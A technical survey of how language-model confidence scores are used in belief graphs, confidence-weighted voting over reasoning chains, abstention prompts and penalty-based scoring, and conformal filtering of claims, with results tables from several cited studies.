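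BeliefBank needed people to supply the rules, but in *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) had the model generate them. Their system, REFLEX, prompts a model for reasons why each possible answer to a question might be true, then for reasons behind those reasons. The model rates its confidence in each statement and in each step from reasons to conclusion. The resulting "belief graph" averages more than 350 nodes per question, and a solver again finds the labels with the lowest total penalty.

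The model's raw confidences were bunched near 0 and 1, so REFLEX converts a confidence c in a statement into a penalty of e^(9(c − 1)) for reversing it. The penalty is 0.64 for a statement at 0.95 and only 0.03 for one at 0.6, so weak beliefs override a strong one less easily. The curve is steeper for the model's own rules, and the penalty for breaking one held at 0.95 is 0.17.

REFLEX made the beliefs much more consistent but hardly changed how many questions the system got right:

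| Test | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

On the EntailmentBank questions used to tune the penalties, accuracy had risen by 3.2 points, so most of that gain didn't carry over to new questions. A rule can show that two beliefs conflict, but the solver uses the weights to choose which one to give up. In one failure, the model strongly believed that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir can always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed the model's correct belief that river deltas can't always provide fresh water. Of the 50 REFLEX errors that Kassner and colleagues examined, about 30% involved a false belief that the solver had failed to correct.

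### Replacing raw scores with measured error rates

A belief at 0.95 should count for less if the model often gives 0.95 to false statements. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier belief graphs for treating confidence as calibrated in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*. They used 120 labelled examples from a set of machine-written biographies to measure how often true and false statements receive each level of P(True). The last column below gives the chance that a statement is true, calculated from their figures. Like their method, the calculation assumes equal numbers of true and false statements.

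| P(True) | Share of true statements | Share of false statements | Chance of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 12% | 30% | 29% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 8% | 13% | 38% |
| 0.9 or more | 65% | 32% | 67% |

A score of 0.95 is therefore only twice as common among true statements as among false ones, and a score of 0.8 is slightly more common among false statements. In the poodle example, the beliefs at 0.9 and 0.95 would count equally, so the error would no longer have the higher weight, and resolving the conflict would depend on other statements.

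The method builds a tree of related statements and combines the measured rates with the logical links between the statements to estimate the probability that the original statement is true. With GPT-3.5, the method had an AUROC of 0.79 on a set of science answers, compared with 0.76 for P(True) alone. On the biographies, it reached 0.81, slightly below the 0.83 of SelfCheckGPT, which compares a statement with repeated samples.

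Hou and colleagues also tested Maieutic Prompting, an earlier method that builds a tree of reasons and resolves conflicts with a solver. On the science answers, its F1 for detecting false statements was 27, compared with 42 for P(True) alone and 57 for their own method. The two methods build their trees differently, so the weights may not explain the whole gap between them. Still, the result shows that resolving contradictions can make a system worse at detecting false statements than using the original confidence scores alone.

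### Votes among chains of reasoning

Voting applies the same idea to whole answers. A reasoning model can attempt a problem hundreds of times, writing a separate chain of reasoning each time, and the system then counts the final answers. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, compared three ways of counting. In each, the total for an answer a is

$$V(a)=\sum_{t\,:\,\text{answer}(t)=a} C_t$$

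In a plain majority vote, every chain t has a weight Cₜ of 1. In a weighted vote, Cₜ is the chain's confidence. A filtered vote keeps only the most confident 90% (mild filtering) or 10% (severe filtering) of the chains for that question, then takes a weighted vote among them.

One method computes confidence at each step by averaging the negative logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities. With only two tokens, an even split gives 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, so the score is higher when one token dominates. The method then averages these scores over the whole chain, its last 2,048 tokens, or its least confident stretch. The result is not a probability and can exceed 1.

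Filtering by rank in this way still gives every question an answer. It can discard correct chains, but this matters only if it changes the winning answer.

In an invented case with 100 chains, 55 reach the wrong answer with a confidence of 10 each, and 45 reach the right answer with a confidence of 11 each. The majority vote and the confidence-weighted vote both pick the wrong answer, the latter by 550 to 495. Keeping only the most confident 10% of chains gives the right answer, because all of those chains reached it. If the 55 less confident chains were right instead, both votes would pick the right answer and the filtering would pick the wrong one.

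The next table gives some of Fu and colleagues' results with 512 chains per question and confidence averaged over each whole chain. AIME and HMMT are American mathematics contests for school students, and the GPT-OSS models are open models from OpenAI.

| Model and test | Majority | Weighted | Top 90% kept | Top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 84.3% |
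| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 80.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 85.7% | 86.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 82.1% | 74.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 93.0% | 80.3% |
| Average of 23 combinations | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.1% | 83.9% |

Weighting alone made almost no difference, probably because the chains for one question have fairly similar confidences, as in the invented case, so weighting changes the result only when the vote is very close. Severe filtering produced both the large gains and the large losses. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to questions on which the model is confidently wrong.

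Measuring confidence over only the last 2,048 tokens raised the average accuracy for severe filtering to 84.5%. GPT-OSS-120B lost less accuracy on HMMT, scoring 88.9%, but Qwen3-8B still fell to 75.7% on AIME 2025. The paper's best-known result, 99.9% for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, comes from this version; a plain majority vote reached 97.0%.

Each of these contest sets has only 30 problems, so the fall from 92.9% to 80.3% is about four problems, and the rise from 69.6% to 84.3% is between four and five. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 runs, but every run drew chains for the same problems from the same pool. The averages are therefore precise for these problems but much less precise as predictions for other problems.

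### Computing saved by abandoning chains

Filtering finished chains saves no computation, since the model has already written them. Fu and colleagues also tested a version that filters during generation. It completes 16 chains, uses them to set a confidence cut-off, and abandons any later chain as soon as its confidence over a stretch of 2,048 tokens falls below the cut-off. It stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the vote weight.

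They compared this with a majority vote of 512 complete chains for three models on four contests. Mild filtering used 19% to 59% fewer tokens and changed accuracy by −0.9 to +1.6 points. Severe filtering used 44% to 85% fewer tokens and changed accuracy by −0.9 to +7.8 points. A smaller fourth model, Qwen3-8B, lost about 4 points on AIME 2025 under severe filtering.

Much of the token saving comes from stopping when the chains agree. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, abandoning chains reduced tokens by 3% under mild filtering and 30% under severe filtering. Adding the stopping rule raised the savings to 56% and 67%. For DeepSeek-8B, however, abandoning chains under severe filtering saved more than half the tokens without the stopping rule. A plain majority vote could also stop when the chains agree, so a comparison with 512 complete chains overstates the benefit of using confidence.

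### Later tests of filtering

Severe filtering did worse in a study with fewer chains. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used 128 chains per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On 300 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a majority vote answered 81.7% correctly. Keeping only the most confident 10% of chains lowered this to 73.3% or 74.7%, depending on the confidence measure, a net loss of more than 20 correct answers. Keeping the most confident 90% gave 81.3% or 82.0%.

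Liu and colleagues suggest that the filter left too few votes, about 13 chains compared with 51 in the earlier experiments. Poor ranking by this small model could also explain the loss. A vote among 13 chains chosen at random would help separate the two explanations, but they don't report one.

They also trained a small network that takes a chain's sequence of confidence values and predicts whether its answer is correct. They kept every chain and used the predictions as weights. This method had the highest accuracy on all three of their tests, but on MMLU it scored 82.4%, answering only about two more questions correctly than the majority vote.

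*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports larger gains from weighting each vote by how confidence changes over the chain. On average, this method beat a plain majority vote by 5.4%, a vote weighted by mean confidence by 4.8%, and severe filtering by 1.7%. Severe filtering therefore also beat the plain majority in these tests, but by less than the new weighting, which discarded no chains.

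The link between a chain's confidence and its quality also depends on the model and the task. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) rates the reasoning itself, including its coherence and factual accuracy, for nine open models on six benchmarks. Selecting the most confident chains improved the reasoning in some cases and worsened it in others. An operator would therefore need to test a strict filter on graded problems like those it will be used for.

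### When a weight is safer than a threshold

Weighting answers by confidence is most useful when several doubtful answers agree for different reasons. Suppose three sources date an event to 1912 with a confidence of 0.4 each, and a fourth dates it to 1915 with 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 leaves only 1915, while a weighted vote gives 1912 by 1.2 to 0.9. If 1912 is correct, the threshold discards three correct answers and keeps the wrong one, while the weighted vote gets the date right.

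Suppose the first three sources report 0.25 each instead. The order of the scores is the same and the threshold still leaves only 1915, but the weighted vote now also chooses 1915, by 0.9 to 0.75. A weighted vote therefore depends on the size of the errors in the scores as well as the ranking of the scores. Recalibration that preserves the order can change which answer wins a weighted vote, but it would not change which chains a top 10% rule keeps.

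An inflated confidence score does less harm when it is one of many. Among 512 chains with similar weights, it makes almost no difference, and the result stays close to a majority vote. In a belief graph, two confident errors can reverse a correct belief, so calibration matters more there. If the sources share a mistake, as repeated samples from one model often do, a weighted vote counts it several times, and better weights or more samples won't remove it.

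Thresholds and REFLEX both need marked answers if the confidence scores are unreliable. REFLEX has nine settings and a threshold has only one, so REFLEX can more easily overfit the marked questions.

A weighted vote always produces a winner, even if that winner has only 30% of the total weight. Where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the system still needs a threshold, which it can apply to the winner's share of the vote. Fu and colleagues use this share to decide when to stop sampling, but a system could also use it to decide whether to answer.

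## Letting models decline to answer

A system can also let the model decide whether to answer by telling it that it may decline. The model then applies its own threshold instead of one chosen by an operator. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of this approach in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and gave them to four models twice. The models had to pick an option the first time, but could also abstain by choosing "5" the second time.

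GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to answer every one. When it could abstain, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 56.6%. Abstaining removed 33.7 percentage points of correct answers and 22.9 points of wrong ones, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%.

| Model | Right when forced to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered | Right answers lost per wrong one removed |
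|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 1.47 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 1.92 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 1.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 0.99 |

(The last two columns follow from the others. The paper gives accuracies of 73.1% for Qwen and 60.5% for Gemma, which don't match its own counts.)

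The last column also gives the break-even penalty for a wrong answer. GPT-4o's abstentions were worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 1.47 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which may well be the case in medicine or law. The more serious problem is GPT-4o's poor selection of questions to skip. Skipping 56.6% of them at random would have lost 36.1 points of right answers and removed 20.5 points of wrong ones. GPT-4o's selection lost only 2.4 points fewer right answers and removed only 2.4 points more wrong ones.

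An outside threshold on the model's option probabilities would probably have done better. In the paper's supplement, these probabilities have an AUROC of 0.75 on the same questions (the main text gives 0.90). If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width with that AUROC of 0.75, showing only the most confident 43.4% of answers would give right answers to about 36% of all questions and wrong answers to about 8%, an accuracy of about 82%.

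The prompt may explain some of the abstentions, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and the phrase "better to be safe than sorry". Every question did have a correct option. The 33.7 points are a net loss rather than an exact count of discarded answers, because the model's preferred option sometimes changed between the two rounds. Its first choice still ranked highest among the four options on 82% of the questions.

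### What drives the decision

Kumaran and colleagues recorded two confidence scores before the models could abstain. One was the probability of the chosen answer, after temperature scaling, and the other was the confidence the model stated by picking one of ten phrases. Low scores of either kind predicted abstention in all four models, and each score contained information that the other did not.

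However, stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the option probabilities. The models' abstentions partly tracked this weak signal, which may be why GPT-4o's choices of when to abstain were only slightly better than random.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly without confidence, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting the difference should lower it. The model abstained on about 28% of questions without any change, on 7.0% with the strongest addition and on 66.5% with the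 strongest subtraction.

This is weaker evidence about confidence than it seems, because Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of the best option and the probability of abstaining. A difference built from that sorting could push the model towards or away from option 5 even if it had little to do with confidence. Pushing the model this way also did little to improve its choice of which questions to answer. Between the two extremes, the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, and accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Per 100 questions, that is about 30 more right answers and 29 more wrong ones.

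### Telling the model which threshold to use

In another test, Kumaran and colleagues gave the models an explicit confidence threshold, T, which ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently from 0 to 100 and to answer only if the rating was above T. Otherwise it should choose "5", which meant asking a better-informed model for help.

GPT-4o abstained more often at higher thresholds, but each 10-point rise in T improved its accuracy on answered questions by only about 1.1 points. A curve fitted to its decisions gives the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain:

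$$T_{50}=1.80\,C-97.6$$

C is the calibrated probability, in percent, of the model's chosen option, and T₅₀ is the threshold at which the model withholds half of its answers with that probability. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have T₅₀ equal to C. For GPT-4o, T₅₀ is 46% when C is 80%, and about 10% when C is 60%. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4o will therefore withhold more than half of the answers that have an 80% chance of being right.

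For the other models, T₅₀ at a confidence of 80% was 54% (Gemma), 67% (Qwen) and 76% (DeepSeek). With the original instruction, Gemma had abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tested 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate. Writing "answer only if you are 80% sure" in a prompt therefore doesn't reliably set a threshold of 0.8.

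### Why tests reward guessing

GPT-4o abstained too readily here, but models are more commonly criticized for guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame much of this on how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy even when p is 0.01.

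Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four right. The first model's accuracy is 60% and the second's is 64%, although the second also gives 36 wrong answers. Developers who train and select models by accuracy will end up with models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. For example, the instructions might be to answer only if confidence is above 75%, because a wrong answer loses three points (from the t/(1 − t) rule in the worked example) and "I don't know" loses none. Stating the penalty lets testers use several thresholds in the same test and check whether the model adapts to each.

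OpenAI, where some of the researchers work, illustrated the argument with two of its own models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini ranks first on a test that counts only correct answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4. The newer model would still have scored slightly higher, at 0, by never answering.

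The newer model's error rate is 49 points lower than o4-mini's and its rate of correct answers is only 2 points lower, a far better ratio than GPT-4o's. But the 2 points don't measure how many correct answers the newer model discarded, because these are two different models and OpenAI's figures don't include the newer model's best guesses on the questions it skipped. With those guesses included, it might have answered more questions correctly than o4-mini, so it may have withheld many correct answers.

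### Does a penalty change the model?

The arithmetic behind this argument is hard to dispute, but a model may not abstain on the right questions once the scoring changes. Penalizing wrong answers encourages the model to abstain without making it better at detecting its own errors.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this with a score equivalent to the one Kalai and colleagues propose. At a threshold of τ, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and abstention earns 0. In an early round of experiments, they trained three open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, using either this score or one that only rewarded correct answers. On two sets of factual questions, the models trained with a penalty for wrong answers scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question.

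That supports the claim that rewards without a penalty train models to guess. But in five of the six cases, the model trained with a penalty still had a negative score, so it would have scored higher by never answering.

In the main experiment, Terven and colleagues used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 with Qwen3-14B. When the prompt stated the threshold but the model had no further training, it still answered 79.4% of TriviaQA questions and got 42.9% of those wrong, for an average score of −0.14. After training with a penalty, four versions of the model answered 28% to 46% of the questions, with error rates of 22% to 31% and average scores close to zero.

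The trained models were more cautious, but changing the threshold had little effect on them. In the two versions trained on each question at several thresholds, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only about 2 percentage points. One of these versions was trained with the same penalty whatever threshold the prompt stated, and its coverage fell about as much as the other's.

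Terven and colleagues point to a possible reason. During training, the model writes several responses to a question, and the training method compares each one's reward with the average of the others. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer gets 0.15 and a wrong one gets −0.85. At 0.6, they get 0.4 and −0.6. The gap is 1 point both times, so if every response is an answer, the comparison is the same at any threshold. The size of the penalty matters only when some responses are abstentions. Terven and colleagues don't claim that this explains all of their results, which varied a lot between training runs.

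A filter outside the model can also discard correct answers when its threshold is strict. The same researchers recalibrated Qwen3-14B's P(True) on 500 marked answers and showed only the answers that scored above the threshold. At 0.85, the filter showed two of the 2,000 TriviaQA answers. Both were correct, but the results for a looser filter imply that the model had given at least 900 correct answers.

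They got better results by training a separate copy of the model on 8,000 marked examples to judge answers. At the 0.85 threshold, this selector showed 20.9% of the answers, and 11.3% of those were wrong. Averaged over both thresholds, it raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. The improvement came from better ranking, with AUROC rising from 0.78 to 0.85. The selector also ranked answers better than the original score did on a second question set, NQ-Open, but its average score there was still slightly below zero. They had calibrated it only on TriviaQA.

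### Announcing rewards in the prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve abstention by changing only the prompt. They asked models for an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1, and told them that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1 and abstaining would earn 0.4. The prompt also listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. When a model abstained, the researchers used a second prompt to get its best guess and counted how many of the withheld answers were correct.

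Zong and colleagues compared this prompt with a plain question, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, and with an outside threshold on stated confidence, set to keep as many answers as I-CALM did. The table shows the outcomes per 1,000 answers from GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts. The counts and points follow from the rates they report.

| Method | Correct shown | Wrong shown | Correct withheld | Wrong withheld | Points at the announced rewards |
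|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 453 | 517 | 3 | 27 | −52 |
| "I don't know" instruction | 226 | 64 | 257 | 453 | 446 |
| Outside threshold | 382 | 182 | 83 | 353 | 374 |
| I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 86 | 350 | 338 |

With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its correct ones. About one in five of the withheld answers was correct, compared with roughly three in five for GPT-4o in the multiple-choice experiment. The tasks differ, but GPT-5 mini's abstentions were clearly far from random.

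The last column is less favourable to I-CALM. With these rewards, answering beats abstaining only if the answer's probability of being correct, p, is above 70%, because p − (1 − p) must exceed 0.4. Only 64.5% of the answers shown under I-CALM were correct. I-CALM earned 338 points, while a model that always abstained would have earned 400. The simple "I don't know" instruction earned the most, even though it withheld more than half of the correct answers.

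Zong and colleagues also score the methods by the share of wrong answers withheld plus the share of correct answers shown, minus 1. Random abstention scores 0 and perfect abstention scores 1. I-CALM scores 0.44, compared with 0.35 for the "I don't know" instruction and 0.48 for the outside threshold. The measure gives the same weight to withholding 1% of the wrong answers as to showing 1% of the correct ones. An operator who cares more about errors may prefer the "I don't know" instruction.

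I-CALM scored higher than the outside threshold on the other two models in the main comparison, with 0.38 against 0.33 on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.49 against 0.28 on Llama 3 8B. The paper's headline gain of 28.7% is the average of an 8% loss, a 16% gain and a 78% gain, so most of it comes from the small Llama model. The plain instruction worked badly for Llama, which then answered only 0.2% of the questions.

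Without the announced rewards in the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions instead of 56%, and its error rate on those it answered rose from 36% to 43%. Without the request for a confidence score, it answered only 25%, with an error rate of 26%. Asking for a confidence score apparently kept the model from abstaining on questions it could have answered.

### Rewards of the wrong size

GPT-5 mini responded to the announced rewards, but not in proportion to them. If a correct answer earns α, a wrong one loses β and abstaining earns γ, a model that maximises its average reward should answer when

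$$p>\frac{\gamma+\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Zong and colleagues changed one reward at a time to an extreme value. The second column below applies the formula.

| Announced rewards (correct, wrong, abstain) | Answer only if p is above | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 94% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 91% |
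| +1, −1, +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

(The first row differs from the I-CALM results above, apparently because this test left out the five principles.)

Multiplying the penalty for a wrong answer by 100 should have stopped almost all answers that were less than certain, but it made no visible difference. A reward of 40 for abstaining had an effect, but the model still gave two-thirds of its correct answers, even though it could have earned far more by never answering.

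These results suggest that stating the penalty is not a quick fix for models already in use. Kalai and colleagues mainly want to change what developers optimise for, and a model trained on tests with many different penalties might learn to take them into account. The Qwen3-14B results suggest that changing the reward alone would not be enough. In the meantime, an operator can get more predictable behaviour by collecting the model's confidence scores and using answers marked right or wrong to choose a threshold, as in the worked example.

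### Radiology models that answer too often

RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, already penalises wrong answers. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the test and its first results. The researchers gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. For each case, a model gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4, or replies "I don't know". A correct diagnosis at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one at high confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero.

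The radiologists had a confidence-weighted score of 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists' accuracy, but scored lower than Claude Fable 5. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at identifying which cases to pass to a human.

According to the research team, several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more, especially open models and those built for medical use. These models tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. If a right answer gains as many points as a wrong answer at the same confidence loses, dropping a group of answers raises the score only when more than half of them are wrong. The larger fault of these models was therefore keeping wrong answers, while GPT-4o's was discarding correct ones.

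A penalty equal to the reward is also mild for medicine, where a confident misdiagnosis can do much more harm than a referral to a specialist. If the penalty were four times the reward, a model would need an 80% chance of being right to justify answering, and models that answer nearly everything would fall further behind.

The scoring may also encourage overstated confidence. If gains and losses match at the lower confidence levels too, an answer with confidence c and probability p of being correct earns points proportional to c(2p − 1) on average. Whenever p is above 0.5, this average is highest at maximum confidence, even if the answer has only a 60% chance of being correct. The Brier score avoids this because reporting 0.6 for that answer gives the best average score. The Decoder doesn't give the points for each confidence level, and the research team hasn't published its full paper, so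 it isn't clear whether RadLE 2.0 has this flaw.

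## Deleting low-confidence claims from long answers

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so withholding the whole answer also discards the true ones. A system can instead split the answer into claims, short statements it can check separately, and delete only those with low confidence scores. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to set the confidence threshold so that at least a chosen share of the filtered answers, such as 90%, contain no false claim. They named the method conformal factuality after conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that attach error guarantees to any model's output.

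### From marked answers to a threshold

The operator needs a target, a way to score claims, and n calibration answers whose claims someone has marked true or false. The method then has four steps:

1. A language model splits each calibration answer into claims, and the system scores every claim.
2. For each calibration answer, the system finds the lowest threshold that leaves no false claim. If it deletes claims that score at or below the threshold, this is the score of the highest-scoring false claim. For an answer with no false claims, the value is minus infinity.
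3. The system sorts these n values from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here 1 − α is the target, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. That value is the threshold for new answers. The system deletes every claim at or below it, and a language model joins the remaining claims into a readable text.

Suppose there are nine calibration answers (the figures are invented). One has no false claims, so it ranks lowest. The highest-scoring false claims in the other eight have scores of 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.81. For a target of 80%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest value, 0.62. For a target of 90%, k is 9 and the threshold is 0.81. The table shows what happens to a new answer about Marie Curie.

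| Claim | Score | True or false | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.95 | True | Kept | Kept |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.90 | True | Kept | Kept |
| She helped to discover polonium | 0.75 | True | Kept | Deleted |
| She was born in 1868 | 0.58 | False | Deleted | Deleted |
| She taught at the Sorbonne | 0.50 | True | Deleted | Deleted |
| She died in Passy | 0.35 | True | Deleted | Deleted |

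At the 80% target, the system removes the error (she was born in 1867) and two true claims. At 90% it removes a third true claim, although no errors remain.

A target of 95% would delete every claim, because k is 9.5 rounded up to 10 and there is no tenth value, so no finite threshold is high enough. A 95% target needs at least 19 calibration answers.

A few high-scoring errors can therefore cause the system to delete many true claims. If the false claim at 0.62 had scored 0.93 instead, the threshold for the 80% target would rise to 0.81, and the system would delete the polonium claim and every other claim in future answers that scored between the old and new thresholds.

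### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee for a new answer is

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is true})\ge 1-\alpha$$

It requires the calibration answers and the new answer to be exchangeable, which means every order of the n + 1 answers is equally likely. Answers to questions drawn at random from one population meet this condition.

The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, although the system doesn't know which claim it is. Exchangeability makes the answer's value from step 2 equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in a ranking with the n calibration values. (The method adds a little random noise to break ties.) The chance that the value is among the lowest k is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of how step 3 defines k. In the example with the 80% target, this chance is 8 in 10. When the value is among the lowest k, the highest-scoring false claim is at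 or below the threshold, so the system deletes it along with any other false claims.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the scores. The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, but the system would have to delete far more true claims to meet it.

The requirement is also stricter than it may appear, because it applies to whole answers. If an answer has 20 claims and each is independently 99% likely to be true, the chance that all 20 are true is only 82%. For that chance to reach 90%, each claim would have to be about 99.5% likely to be true.

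Mohri and Hashimoto point out that the guarantee is an average in two respects. It averages over questions, so answers on one topic can contain errors much more often than the target allows if answers on another contain fewer. It also averages over possible calibration sets. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, k is 30, so the threshold is the highest of the 30 values. That threshold is too low if all 30 values lie below the level needed for 95% of answers. The chance of this is 0.95³⁰, so an operator who calibrates once and keeps the threshold has about a 21% chance of missing the target. Dong and Shinnou's method, which limits errors among accepted answers, lets the operator choose this risk in advance.

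### GPT-4's answers in 2024

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 GPT-4 answers for each of three datasets. FActScore contains requests for short biographies, Natural Questions contains real Google searches, and MATH contains competition problems, where each step of the solution counts as a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto labeled the claims themselves after finding many errors in paid annotators' work on earlier projects, and they counted subjective claims as true.

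Their best practical score was sampling frequency. GPT-4 wrote five more answers to each question, and the score of a claim was the number of these answers that supported it. These are approximate results:

| Set | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25% | 80% | half |
| Natural Questions | 75% | 90% | a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

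(The introduction to the paper gives slightly different figures, including 95% for MATH after filtering.)

Most of the biographies lost about half their claims. The filtered text on Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, still describes his newspaper work, books and teaching, but the filter removed his date of birth and award nominations. It deleted every claim about Luis Guillermo Rivera, a Colombian high jumper, leaving only a recommendation to use a search engine.

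They also tried GPT-4's stated confidence as the score. They told it to give 1 to obvious facts, such as that the earth is round, and 0 to very obscure ones, such as the birthdays of little-known people. A filter that uses this score deletes obscure facts first, even when they are true, so it favours generic statements.

### Why an empty answer counts as correct

An empty answer contains no false claim, so it meets the requirement. The proof depends on this convention. If every claim in a calibration answer is false, only deleting all of them meets the requirement, so step 2 would have no solution if an empty answer counted as a failure.

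Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, separate the two ways of meeting the requirement:

$$P(\text{supported})=1-P(\text{non-empty})+P(\text{non-empty})\times P(\text{supported}\mid\text{non-empty})$$

"Supported" means a reference source supports every remaining claim, and "non-empty" means at least one claim remains. The first two terms on the right give the share of empty answers. A system could delete 95% of its answers at random and meet a 95% target even if all the other answers contained errors.

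A system can meet the target even when many of its non-empty answers are unsupported, because empty answers count as supported. If 95% of all answers count as supported and half are non-empty, then 90% of the non-empty ones are supported. That figure falls to 75% if only 20% of answers are non-empty, and to 50% if only 10% are.

### GPT-6 Luna with retrieved evidence

Rehman and Yeh tested the method in autumn 2026 on systems that search Wikipedia before answering. The system first searches using the question itself, and the model then decides whether to search again, up to three searches in total. The model writes an answer from the passages it has found, and the filter deletes claims from that answer. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B, with 60 questions each from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. For every target, they randomly split the 60 questions into 30 for calibration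 and 30 for testing, and averaged the results over 100 splits.

This table gives GPT-6 Luna's results on Natural Questions. "Fully supported" means that every claim in the answer has support.

| Target | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Fully supported, among non-empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65.33% |
| 80% | 79.27% | 62.95% | 78.06% |
| 85% | 63.03% | 46.56% | 82.23% |
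| 90% | 51.37% | 36.04% | 84.53% |
| 92.5% | 35.77% | 23.74% | 86.15% |
| 95% | 17.23% | 10.72% | 89.14% |

At the 95% target, the filter raised full support among non-empty answers from 65.33% to 89.14%, but it reduced coverage to 17.23%. The identity gives an overall rate of about 98%, of which 83 points come from empty answers. (This is approximate, because the identity doesn't hold exactly for averages over splits.)

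Many of the answers the filter emptied had been fully supported. Before filtering, 65.33% of questions had a fully supported answer, but afterwards only 17.23% had any answer at all. Even if all the remaining answers had been fully supported from the start, the filter must have emptied fully supported answers to at least 65.33 − 17.23 = 48.10% of the questions. That is nearly three-quarters of the fully supported answers the model had written. The figures also imply that the filter deleted roughly 87% of the supported claims.

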